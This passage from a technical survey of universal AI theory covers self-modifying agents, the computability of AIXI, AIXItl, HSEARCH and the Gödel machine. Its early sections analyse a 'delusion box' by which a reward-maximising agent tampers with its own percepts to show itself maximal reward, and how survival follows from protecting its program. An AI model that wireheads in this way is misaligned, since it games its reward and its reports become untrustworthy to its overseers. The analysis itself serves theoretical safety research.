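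The assumptions of Everitt and colleagues exclude this offer, because the reward depends on the rewrite. Without those assumptions, a realistic agent may sensibly accept. If the chess agent could earn 1 at every step as a simpleton, accepting would be worth 100 and playing on only 60. But if the offer might be false, and accepting a false offer is worth 5, the agent should accept only if it thinks the offer is true with probability above about 0.58. An agent that accepts a false offer can't undo the rewrite.

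Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also from 2011, first considers an agent that cannot change its program but can control its own percepts through a "delusion box", a device that alters observations and rewards before they reach the agent. A reward-maximising agent will set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, believing that the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r) is enough, which is two thirds when r = 0.5.

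Realistic valuation doesn't prevent this, because the agent's utility function never changes. The chess agent would refuse to redefine its utility as 1 but might alter the chess program to report a win after every move. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw percepts. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this as the natural way to avoid self-deception, but grants that the model must be accurate, since mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, could be fatal.

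Ring and Orseau then let the environment write to the agent's program as well as read it, so that the agent can in effect die. In their main example, the only possible programs are the original one and a simpleton that sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent can always show itself a reward of 1 with the original program, so its reward is 1 exactly when that program is intact, and maximising reward is the same as surviving. The argument covers only this special case, with an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from agents that have to learn, but they don't prove it.

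They also consider an agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations, one that seeks correct predictions, and one that seeks knowledge. The first two may also use the box, but then they can't see dangers outside it. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because observations it fabricates teach it little about the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the most suitable design for general AI. It behaves as intended, but it seeks only knowledge, so it would have no reason to win at chess.

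Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further. The agent proposes its next policy, but the environment decides which policy it actually gets. The value of a policy is

V(πₜ, h) = E[ γₜu(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′) ],

where πₜ₊₁ is the policy that the environment returns. This is a realistic valuation in a world that can interfere with the agent, for instance when people install better code. It also defeats any hope of an agent that eventually does as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, some environment recognises its program and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving 1 to all others. In a final version the environment also runs the agent's computations, so that no separate machine is left. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, use a similar model for agents that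 approve a rewrite only if they can prove it safe.

### Nearly optimal agents

The theorem on realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it only comes close. They call an agent an ε-optimiser at a history if the action it chooses there is worth at most ε less than the best one. For a self-modifying agent that is an ε-optimiser at the start, they prove that at step t

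E[Q(h, πₜ(h))] ≥ E[Q(h, π₁(h))] − min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The averages are over the histories the agent may have produced by step t, and Q counts utility from step t onwards without discounting it back to the start. So the policy the agent uses at step t may be worse than the initial one by an amount that grows exponentially with t, until it reaches the largest possible loss.

The proof uses only discounting. A loss of δ at step t lowers the value at the start by γ^(t−1)δ, which can be at most ε. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε now will therefore accept a successor that loses ε/γ from the next step on, because that loss counts for only ε today. That successor may in turn accept a loss of ε/γ², and the permitted loss keeps growing in this way at each step. With γ = 0.99, it grows by about 1 per cent per step. Starting from ε = 0.01, it is about 0.03 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501,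 and by step 918 it reaches 100, the highest possible value. Heavier discounting makes it grow faster. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and the agent may lose all of it by step 67.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. Suppose one action gives a utility of 1 and the other gives 0, and each policy in a long series specifies the next. The first 917 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action, so the agent gets no utility from step 918 on. At the start, the plan's value is still less than 0.01 below the maximum of 100, so it counts as nearly optimal.

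A single fixed policy that takes the good action 917 times and then the bad one would have the same value at the start. Self-modification matters because it can remove the procedure that would otherwise keep the agent close to optimal. An agent that cannot rewrite itself, and whose procedure is accurate to within ε at every history, still loses at most ε at step 918. Tětek and colleagues' theorem assumes near-optimality only at the start, although they suggest that their results show drift even when the error is bounded at every step. If every successor were also an ε-optimiser at the history it actually faced, the loss would never exceed ε.

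The bound also holds only on average. Suppose a certain first percept has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With γ = 0.99, an agent could adopt a successor that earns no reward after that percept. The agent would lose 99 if the percept occurred, but its expected loss would still be less than 0.01.

None of this lowers the agent's own discounted utility by more than ε. But it matters to people who care about what happens at step 918 for its own sake and gave the agent a discount factor only to make planning manageable. The result describes a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate.

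Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. Such an agent won't adopt a successor that is worse by its own lights, so its losses have the same bound at every step, with or without self-modification. If its utility function is off by at most ε at each history, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 100 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. An error of the same size in its probabilities for the next percept can cost much more, because such errors accumulate along a predicted future. The bound is then

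2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 18 out of 100. That is a large loss from a small error, but rewriting itself doesn't make it any larger.

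## How uncomputable the optimal policy is

Everitt and colleagues' theorem on realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds its best action. No program can find AIXI's best action, even with unlimited time and memory. Genewein and colleagues call this the "big crux", and the intelligence score that AIXI maximises is uncomputable too. Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, because only for some can a program make guesses that eventually become right. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how uncomputable AIXI is.

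### Levels of uncomputability

A question is decidable if some program always halts with the right answer. Whether a given program halts within 1,000 steps is decidable, because one can run it for that long and check. But no program can decide, for every program, whether it ever halts. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite, looping forever if H answers that D halts and halting if H answers that it doesn't. H would then be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

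Halting is still semi-decidable. One can run the program and answer "yes" if it halts, but however long it runs, one can't safely answer "no".

A question is limit computable if some program can make a series of guesses that changes only finitely often and settles on the right answer. For example, to answer whether another program halts, it can run that program, guessing "no" at first and switching to "yes" if the program halts. The guesses always settle on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final.

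Whether a program halts on every input is not even limit computable. It would become limit computable with a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program halts. One could then guess "yes" and check the inputs one by one, switching to "no" at the first input on which the program runs forever.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in them. "There is a step at which the program halts" is a Σ₁ question, and its negation is Π₁. "For every input there is a step at which the program halts" is Π₂. The classes written Δ lie in between:

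- Δ₁ contains the decidable questions.
- Δ₂ contains the limit-computable ones.
- Δ₃ contains those that are limit computable with a halting oracle.
- Δ₄ requires a stronger oracle, which also solves the halting problem for programs that consult the first one.

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable. Such an ideal has an "anytime algorithm", which gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped and gets as close as desired to the right answer if it runs long enough. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that limit computability is the highest level an ordinary machine can approach. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal above this level would be useless as a guide to practical research.

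This requirement is minimal because no computable formula gives a time by which the guesses must be right. Such a formula for the halting problem would make that problem decidable. An agent that has to act now must therefore use its current guess, even if that guess is poor.

### Planning in a known environment

Planning can take a lot of computation even if the agent knows exactly how its environment works. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies decision processes with finitely many states. If the agent can see the current state, the time needed to find an optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The best continuation depends only on the state and the time left, so the agent can work backwards and evaluate each action once per state and step. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, this takes 80 evaluations,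 whereas the full expectimax tree has a trillion branches. The problem is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so highly parallel computers most likely can't speed it up dramatically.

If the state is hidden and the agent sees only clues to it, the best action may depend on every clue so far. Planning over a finite horizon is then PSPACE-complete, so a computer can do it with a polynomial amount of memory but probably not in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that an agent probably couldn't carry out an optimal policy efficiently even after unlimited preparation. If the agent sees no clues, the problem is somewhat easier (NP-complete), because a plan is then a fixed list of actions. Leike and Hutter cite a later result that planning with hidden states is just as hard when actions only gather information, for example when a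 doctor orders tests that don't affect the illness.

Restricting the search to policies with short descriptions still leaves a hard problem. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even calculating the expected reward of one such policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that planning with hidden states and an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no program can always tell whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. This holds with or without discounting, but the paper's proof that the best value can't be approximated covers only undiscounted rewards. Under discounting, an agent can estimate the best value as accurately as it likes by planning up to its effective horizon. If the threshold is 0.7 and the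 best value is 0.71, an estimate accurate to 0.004 shows that the value is above the threshold. But if the best value is exactly 0.7, no estimate, however accurate, can rule out a slightly higher value.

### The results for AIXI

AIXI faces a similar problem in an unknown environment, which may be anything a program can describe. Leike and Hutter find that the difficulty depends on whether the agent must be exactly optimal or only ε-optimal, whether it has a finite lifetime or discounts an infinite future, and which of two definitions of value it uses. The table gives the level they assign to each version. For comparison, the last row describes an agent that knows its environment, which must be computable and certain to continue forever.

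| Agent | Optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value, discounting | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, iterative value, finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, recursive value, discounting | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, recursive value, finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Known environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

For any one finite lifetime, only finitely many histories matter, so a program could in principle store the optimal action for each in a table. In the finite-lifetime rows, Leike and Hutter therefore classify a single procedure that takes the lifetime as an input and must work for every finite lifetime.

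The entries are upper bounds, so a version may be easier to compute than its entry suggests. Leike and Hutter's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for iterative value with discounting on some universal machines. In that case, even an ε-optimal version is not limit computable. They also prove that exactly optimal AIXI with recursive value is uncomputable, but leave a gap between that lower bound and the upper bound of Δ₃.

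### Ties

When two actions have the same value, the agent can take either, but it is hard to find out that the values are the same. A program that approximates AIXI keeps improving its estimate of each action's value. If the true values differ by 0.1, the ranking settles once both estimates are accurate to within 0.04. If the true values are equal, the ranking may keep changing forever, and the program's choice may change with it.

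Leike uses this to prove that optimal policies in some environments encode answers to Π₂ questions. Action β always gives a reward of 1 forever. The effect of action α depends on a hidden number i, which could be anything. If a certain program halts on input i, α gives the same reward as β, and otherwise the environment ends. The two actions are therefore equally good only if the program halts on every input, and a policy that prefers α in ties takes α in exactly that case. The difficulty in this example comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule, because an agent that always took β would earn just as much.

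Accepting a small loss removes the problem. For instance, the program can keep its current choice until the estimate for another action exceeds the current one's by a fixed margin. Because the estimates converge, they eventually change too little to cause another switch. The small losses at successive steps add up, but with γ = 0.99 a margin of ε/100 keeps the total within ε. Leike and Hutter instead round values to a grid, and show that ε-optimality lowers the difficulty by one level. They add that ε may shrink towards zero as the agent ages, so the agent's value can still converge to the best possible.

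### Rewards in a world that may end

The other difficulty comes from the mixture's missing probability, which one can read as the chance that the environment ends. In his 2005 book, Hutter defined value by calculating expectimax up to step m and letting m grow without limit. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value and compare it with a recursive one. After history h, a policy has the values

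iterative: (1/Γₜ) · lim(m→∞) Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ | h) · (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ)

recursive: (1/Γₜ) · Σ(k ≥ t) Σ ν(eₜ…eₖ | h) · γₖrₖ

Here, sums with no stated range are over percept sequences, and the policy supplies the actions. The recursive value weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, whereas the iterative value counts a reward only if the environment never ends afterwards.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that maximises iterative value takes the second. If the environment has a 1 per cent chance of ending at every step, its chance of lasting forever is zero, so the iterative value of every policy is zero, however high the rewards. The two definitions agree only if the environment is certain to continue.

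The recursive value is also easier to compute. Because rewards are never negative, including more steps cannot lower the sum, so a program can approximate it from below by running all the candidate environments in parallel and adding their contributions as they arrive. The program must then divide by the probability of the history so far, which it also approximates from below. The ratio can rise or fall as the two estimates improve. If they start at 0.02 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.4. It falls to 0.25 when the second estimate rises to 0.08, then rises to 0.5 when the first reaches 0.04. But the ratio converges, so the value is limit computable.

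With the iterative value, the sum can fall as m grows, because an environment that has lasted so far may end later. A claim about the limit is therefore a claim about all later m, which adds another "for all" and raises the level by one. A finite lifetime avoids the limit, but the iterative definition still ignores rewards from histories that end early.

AIXI is therefore limit computable with the recursive definition and a tolerance of ε, even with an infinite horizon. Leike extends this to exploring agents with a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided its effective horizon grows slowly enough.

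### Why the limit-computable agent is still not computable

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's exact policy. Leike and Hutter construct an environment μ that runs this program and gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows it, and reward 1 forever after the agent first deviates. Since μ is computable, it has positive weight w(μ) in the mixture. As in Orseau's corridor argument, AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, here 0. Its belief in μ never falls below w(μ), so deviating is always worth at least w(μ). AIXI would therefore eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

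The argument works for every universal machine. It also covers an agent whose tolerance shrinks to zero, since the tolerance eventually drops below w(μ), but not an agent with a fixed tolerance ε, because w(μ) may be smaller than ε. Leike and Hutter handle that case by building the halting problem into the prior.

Suppose all programs are numbered. An environment ν behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ until the agent has observed a run of ones followed by a zero, where the length of the run picks out a program. If the agent now takes α, it gets a reward of 1/2 at every later step. If it takes β, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step if the chosen program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments because one can approximate its probabilities from below by running the chosen program. The estimated probability of a reward after β stays at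 zero until the program halts, and then rises.

The new mixture is ½ν + ⅛ξ. As with the dogmatic prior, experience up to the zero leaves the relative weights unchanged, at 0.8 for ν and 0.2 for ξ. If the program halts, β is worth at least 0.8 and α at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. If it doesn't halt, α is worth at least 0.4 and β at most 0.2. The two actions differ in value by at least 0.2 in both cases, so a policy that stays within 1/9 of the optimum must take β exactly when the program halts. Anyone who could compute such a policy could decide whether any given program halts by feeding the policy the right history and checking which action it takes.

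This result is stronger because it rules out computing approximate answers to within 1/9, but it holds only for suitably chosen universal machines.

### Death or ignorance

In both the recursive value and the halting example, missing probability represents a chance that the environment ends. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same interpretation.

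Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that missing probability is equivalent to a chance of death, meaning entry into a state with zero reward forever. An agent whose rewards are all negative would try to die, since zero is the best it can get. So subtracting 1 from every reward can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. The missing probability arises because some programs in the mixture stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all in advance. Solomonoff's remedy is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing part as ignorance instead.

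Suppose a mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5 and tails 0.3. If the missing 0.2 is the probability of death, there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent sees neither. If it represents ignorance, the coin will certainly land heads or tails, and the probability of heads is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The agent then has a set of possible probability distributions, called a credal set, and needs a rule for choosing actions given that set.

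Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility u is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upwards.

For each level b, ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the mixture guarantees to outcomes with a utility of at least b. If heads is worth 1 and tails 0.4, this probability is 1 up to level 0.4 and 0.5 from there to level 1, so the integral is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Giving all the missing probability to tails, the worse outcome, produces the same value. In general, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set. If the missing probability means death and death is worth 0, the value is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62.

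For AIXI with the usual rewards, the two readings give the same value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards, none of them negative and one of them 0. This is because the worst possible continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

Reading missing probability as death or as ignorance leads to different results if 0 is not a possible reward. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the agent expects a reward of at least 1 at every step, which raises the value of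 action 2 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, but their approach has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, then a program can also approximate its Choquet value from below. This generally fails for expected reward under the death reading when rewards may be negative. Approximation from below doesn't improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit-computable values, but it can help to prove that AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, converges to AIXI.

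## AIXItl, a bounded agent that runs only programs with proved value estimates

A program can approximate AIXI's values from below, but it can't compute how close its approximation is. In 2000 Hutter used such lower bounds to design AIXItl, a computable agent that runs many candidate programs and follows whichever one can guarantee the most future reward. In the name, t is the maximum number of steps a candidate may take in each cycle of action and percept, and l is the candidate's maximum length in bits.

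Hutter first considered a simpler design, which keeps AIXI's planning but restricts the mixture to environments with short, fast programs. He expected this agent to outperform every agent that plans by brute force in one such environment, while taking about 2^l times as long. But brute-force planners can perform poorly. A chess program that evaluates every line of play within a reasonable time plays very badly, and good ones rely on shortcuts. Hutter therefore designed AIXItl to compare complete agents, whatever methods they use.

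### Why an estimate needs a proof

In each cycle, a candidate program p reads the history h and outputs an action and a number w(h), which estimates the reward p would collect if it also chose all later actions. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule would be useless without a further condition, because AIXItl would always follow a program that output an enormous number every cycle.

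AIXItl can't check an estimate against the program's true value in the universal mixture, V(p, h), because that value is uncomputable. Trial runs wouldn't settle the matter either, since a program might estimate accurately for a million cycles and then start to exaggerate. Hutter therefore admits a program only if there is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that

w(h) ≤ V(p, h) for every history h.

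He calls this condition VA(p), for "valid approximation". A program may underestimate its value by any amount but may never overestimate it. The condition also covers histories with actions that p would not have chosen, because AIXItl may follow other programs before it switches to p.

If rewards are never negative, safe estimates are easy to construct. Suppose a program has a fixed plan and works out what the plan would earn in one environment after another. In an environment with a 3-bit description the plan earns 8 in total, and in another with a 5-bit description it also earns 8. With the usual weights, these two contribute 8 × 2^−3 + 8 × 2^−5 = 1.25 to the plan's value. The remaining environments can only add to this, so the program can stop at any point and output the sum so far. (Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history, which complicates the approximation of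 AIXI's values. All candidates face the same history, so the division would not change their ranking.)

A candidate does not have to simulate every environment. Some environments carry a lot of weight because their programs are short, but those programs are slow. If it is easy to prove that a longer program produces the same output faster, as often happens with programs for the digits of π, a candidate can count the rewards from such an environment without running the slow program.

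### What AIXItl matches

AIXItl has a third limit, L, on the length of proofs. It works as follows.

1. It generates all 2^L strings of L bits and keeps those that are valid proofs of VA(p) for some program p.
2. It discards every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each. A program that hasn't finished by then gets the estimate 0 and an arbitrary action.
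4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, receives a percept and goes back to step 3.

Let p be any program of at most l bits that needs at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of VA(p) no longer than L. Hutter proved that, after every history, AIXItl acts on an estimate at least as high as p's. This follows directly because p is on AIXItl's list and AIXItl picks the highest estimate there. AIXItl's program is short because, apart from a fixed part, it only has to specify the limits l, t and L.

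The theorem compares estimates, so AIXItl may earn less than a program it beats in this comparison. For example, AIXItl prefers a program that is worth 0.2 and can justify an estimate of 0.2 to one that is worth 0.9 but can justify an estimate of only 0.1. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, any program finds good actions without some process that justifies them. But he concedes that it may be impossible to turn this justification into a good estimate in reasonable time. Some good programs may also have estimates that are always valid, but with no proof of their validity or only a proof longer than L.

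Because it switches between programs, AIXItl can also overestimate its own future reward, even though no program on its list ever does. Suppose, leaving the weights aside, that p directs the agent down a corridor with a reward of 10 at the end. In the first cycle, p outputs the estimate 10. In the second, it can establish only 0 within its t steps, which is still a valid underestimate. Another program, which directs the agent back for a reward of 1, outputs 1. If no other estimate is higher in either cycle, AIXItl enters the corridor on an estimate of 10, then turns back and collects 1.

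Hutter discusses the related problem that one program may be unable to continue another's strategy. Taking over a chess game from another player is hard, but replacing a player between games does little harm. He expects few problems in environments that divide into loosely connected episodes, such as separate chess games.

### The cost of proofs and programs

Checking a proof takes a number of steps proportional to the square of its length, so the setup takes on the order of L² · 2^L steps. Each cycle then takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 10^36 steps per action. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need 40 billion years to choose one action. A limit of 100 bits leaves room for only about a dozen characters of ordinary text.

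The setup takes far more computation. A proof that a program never overestimates has to specify the program, so L must be larger than l, typically much larger. If L is 1,000, the setup takes about 10^307 steps, as many as AIXItl would need to choose 10^271 actions.

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, called AIXItl only a first step and suggested heuristic search or advanced theorem provers instead of blind enumeration. A better prover would shorten the setup, but AIXItl would still have to run every program on its list in every cycle. Hutter thought eliminating the factor 2^l without losing generality would probably be very difficult.

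### Hutter's search algorithm

Two years later, Hutter (2002) described a theoretical solution in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The method, now known as HSEARCH, grew out of his work on AIXItl. It starts from a formal specification of the right answers or any program that computes them, however slowly. Apart from a small factor and some added time, it solves the problem as fast as any program that provably gives the same answers within a provable time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that a problem is "well-defined" in Hutter's sense if its solutions have proofs of correctness and time bounds that are quick to compute.

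An older method, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, runs all programs in parallel and checks their answers. A program of n bits gets a fraction 2^−n of the computing time, so a 100-bit program takes 2^100 times as long as it would alone. Levin's method also needs a quick way to check answers. One can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, but there is no similarly quick check that an action is the best one for an agent.

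HSEARCH looks for proofs instead, and only one candidate solution at a time gets most of the computing time. It runs three processes side by side:

- The first gets 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all proofs and lists each program that provably gives the right answers, together with a proved bound on its running time.
- The second, also with 10 per cent, calculates these bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
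- The third gets 80 per cent. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then the best one at that point for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes.

For an input x, the total time is at most

5 · b(x) + d · s(x) + c,

where b(x) is the proved time bound of any program on the list and s(x) is the time needed to calculate that bound. The numbers d and c depend on the program and its proof but not on x.

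The factor of 5 comes from the repeated runs. If the best program needs 1,024 steps, a run of 1,024 steps may stop just before the program finishes, so the third process must then do a run of 2,048. By the end of that run, it has used 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 steps. That is 80 per cent of the total, so the total is about 5,119, or roughly five times 1,024. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that Hutter later found a way to bring the factor as close to 1 as desired.

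Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and Strassen's faster method takes on the order of n^2.81. If a method of order n² log n exists, along with a proof that it is correct and that fast, HSEARCH achieves the same order without anyone having to discover the method.

The drawback is c, which covers the search for the proof and grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives about 10^309 steps, leaving aside a further unspecified constant. HSEARCH runs this search only once if it keeps its list for later inputs, but *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that constants beyond 2^500 are meaningless in our universe. It suggests that both Levin's method and HSEARCH may be only academic exercises.

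The theorem depends on the requirement of proof. Manuel Blum had shown that some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them is much slower than some other. HSEARCH avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs without proofs. But as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter, the formal system cannot prove that HSEARCH itself always gives the right answers. Such a proof would also prove the system consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if the system is in fact consistent. HSEARCH still works, because nobody has to prove its correctness inside the system before running it. This limit matters more for AIXItl, which runs only programs that come with a proof.

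### The Gödel prior

Leike used this weakness to construct a universal machine on which AIXItl has no programs to run. His formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let q be a program that lists all the theorems of PA and halts if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, q never halts, but PA cannot prove that q never halts.

Leike builds a new machine U′ from any universal machine U. In cycle k, U′ first runs q for k steps. If q has halted, U′ outputs the estimate 2 for whatever candidate it is running. Otherwise it does what U would do. Leike scales values so that none exceeds 1, so an estimate of 2 is always too high.

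If PA is consistent, q never halts and every program produces the same output on U′ as on U. AIXI would therefore behave the same. But the change makes AIXItl fail, for the following reason.

1. PA can prove that if q ever halts, every candidate outputs an estimate of 2 at some point, so no candidate satisfies VA.
2. If PA could prove VA(p) for even one program p, it could therefore also prove that q never halts.
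3. That would be a proof of PA's own consistency, which PA cannot give if it is consistent.

So AIXItl's list stays empty, however large t, l and L are, and it never acts. It cannot even admit a program written to always output the estimate 0, because on U′ that program too would output 2 if PA were inconsistent.

The argument depends on the verification condition covering every history. For any particular k, PA can prove that q hasn't halted after k steps, but it can't prove that q never halts. An agent with a known, finite lifetime could therefore avoid the problem in principle by proving VA only for that many cycles, though the proofs might have to be very long. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent would also solve the problem for AIXItl on U′. But someone could then build another machine that searches for contradictions in the enlarged system, and Leike's result applies to every system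 that can't prove its own consistency.

Nobody would choose U′ or a dogmatic prior by accident. But AIXItl can fail in a way that AIXI cannot, because its behaviour depends on a formal system as well as a universal machine. The formal system could also be unsound, in which case it may prove VA for a program that overestimates its own value, and AIXItl will follow that program.

The construction also affects whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits grow. Hutter stated in 2000 that it does. In his 2003 overview, he says only that he expects this "in some sense", because a program can approximate AIXI's value from below as closely as desired and, in his view, has a provably valid estimate. On U′ no such proof exists, so AIXItl cannot converge to AIXI.

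### Cutting off a convergent approximation

Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and proposes a simpler computable agent. With the recursive definition of value, an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable. The simpler agent runs the program that approximates this version for a fixed number of steps, then takes its current guess. For any given history, it will choose the ε-optimal action once the step limit is high enough. It needs no formal system, and the Gödel prior doesn't affect it.

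The cut-off agent can't tell whether its current guess is any good. When AIXItl follows a program, it has a lower bound on what that program would earn under the universal prior if the program kept choosing the actions. The bound may be very low, but it is valid if the formal system is sound.

Leike adds that HSEARCH can speed up the cut-off approximation, and that the result is very similar but not identical to AIXItl. Relying on proofs is safer here because HSEARCH can still run the original program if it finds no proof of a faster one. A failed search uses up time but doesn't leave the agent without an action. With a bad prior, even a fast and accurate approximation would make the same mistakes as AIXI.

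### Approximations that people have built

The agents that researchers have run use neither proofs nor a mixture over all programs. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) describes its agent, MC-AIXI, as the first practical one built from AIXI theory. MC-AIXI replaces AIXI's environments with models that predict each bit from a limited number of preceding bits. It averages over all these models efficiently using context tree weighting, and plans by sampling possible futures.

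Veness and colleagues tested an improved version in nine small domains, including mazes, tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker game. It did at least as well as two other learning agents in every domain where they were compared. The largest domain was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. In Pacman, the agent's models used the previous 96 bits, less than four cycles of play, and the agent planned four steps ahead. Because planning much further ahead would have taken too much computation, the researchers also had it take random actions while it learned.

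This work is more than fifteen years old but is still the usual reference. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) calls practical approximation a key area of interest and cites this work as its example. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) presents Self-AIXI as another approximation. Self-AIXI needs less planning, but its general form still uses a universal mixture and is no more computable than AIXI.

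Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI in 2026 and compared it with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, the simplified poker game and a 4 × 4 grid. Both agents used context tree weighting, AIQI to predict its returns and MC-AIXI to model the environment. AIQI chooses actions much faster because it does no planning. Over eight runs of each task, it earned more reward for the same computing time. To keep the tests manageable, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI only 40 simulated futures per action on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. They note that MC-AIXI can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. The results therefore show which agent does better with limited computation, on tasks far simpler than those the theory was meant for.

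## The Gödel machine and the theorem it must prove before rewriting itself

AIXItl can follow any program that comes with the right proof, but it cannot change the routine that searches for proofs or the one that runs every listed program in every cycle. Those two routines account for nearly all of its computation. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that can rewrite all of its software, including both routines, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design, and revised the paper until 2006.

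### Solver, searcher and axioms

A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side, a solver and a searcher. The solver deals with the environment and earns rewards. It can be any agent, even a poor one, and Schmidhuber suggests AIXItl. The searcher looks for a rewriting program, which he calls a switchprog, and a proof that running it would be an improvement. A switchprog may change one line of the solver or overwrite both programs completely.

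The hardware performs one elementary operation per time step. Its state, s, is everything in its memory, including the software, the clock and the latest input. The usual utility function is

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where r(t) is the reward at the current step t, T is the last step of the machine's life and Env is the state of the environment. This is the value of a policy without discounting, with one important difference. It depends on the machine's whole memory and not just on its history of actions and percepts, so it takes account of how long the software spends computing. If the machine thinks for a thousand steps before acting, it loses whatever it could have earned in that time. The machine need not know T in advance, and it may gain from actions that prolong its life.

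The initial software also contains axioms of six kinds:

- The hardware. One axiom might state that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless a certain bit signals a jump.
- Rewards and costs. For example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- The environment. These axioms may be as weak as "its probabilities are computable" or may describe it completely.
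- Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings of symbols.
- The initial contents of the memory, including the software.
- The utility function.

In principle, the machine can use these axioms to prove statements about what a program would do on its hardware, how long that would take and how much reward to expect.

### Self-description without circularity

The axioms describe the initial software, but they are also part of it. A complete description inside the software would seem to need a description of itself, and so on without end. It is true that no finite text can contain a full copy of itself and something else besides. But a text can contain instructions for producing a copy, as this one does:

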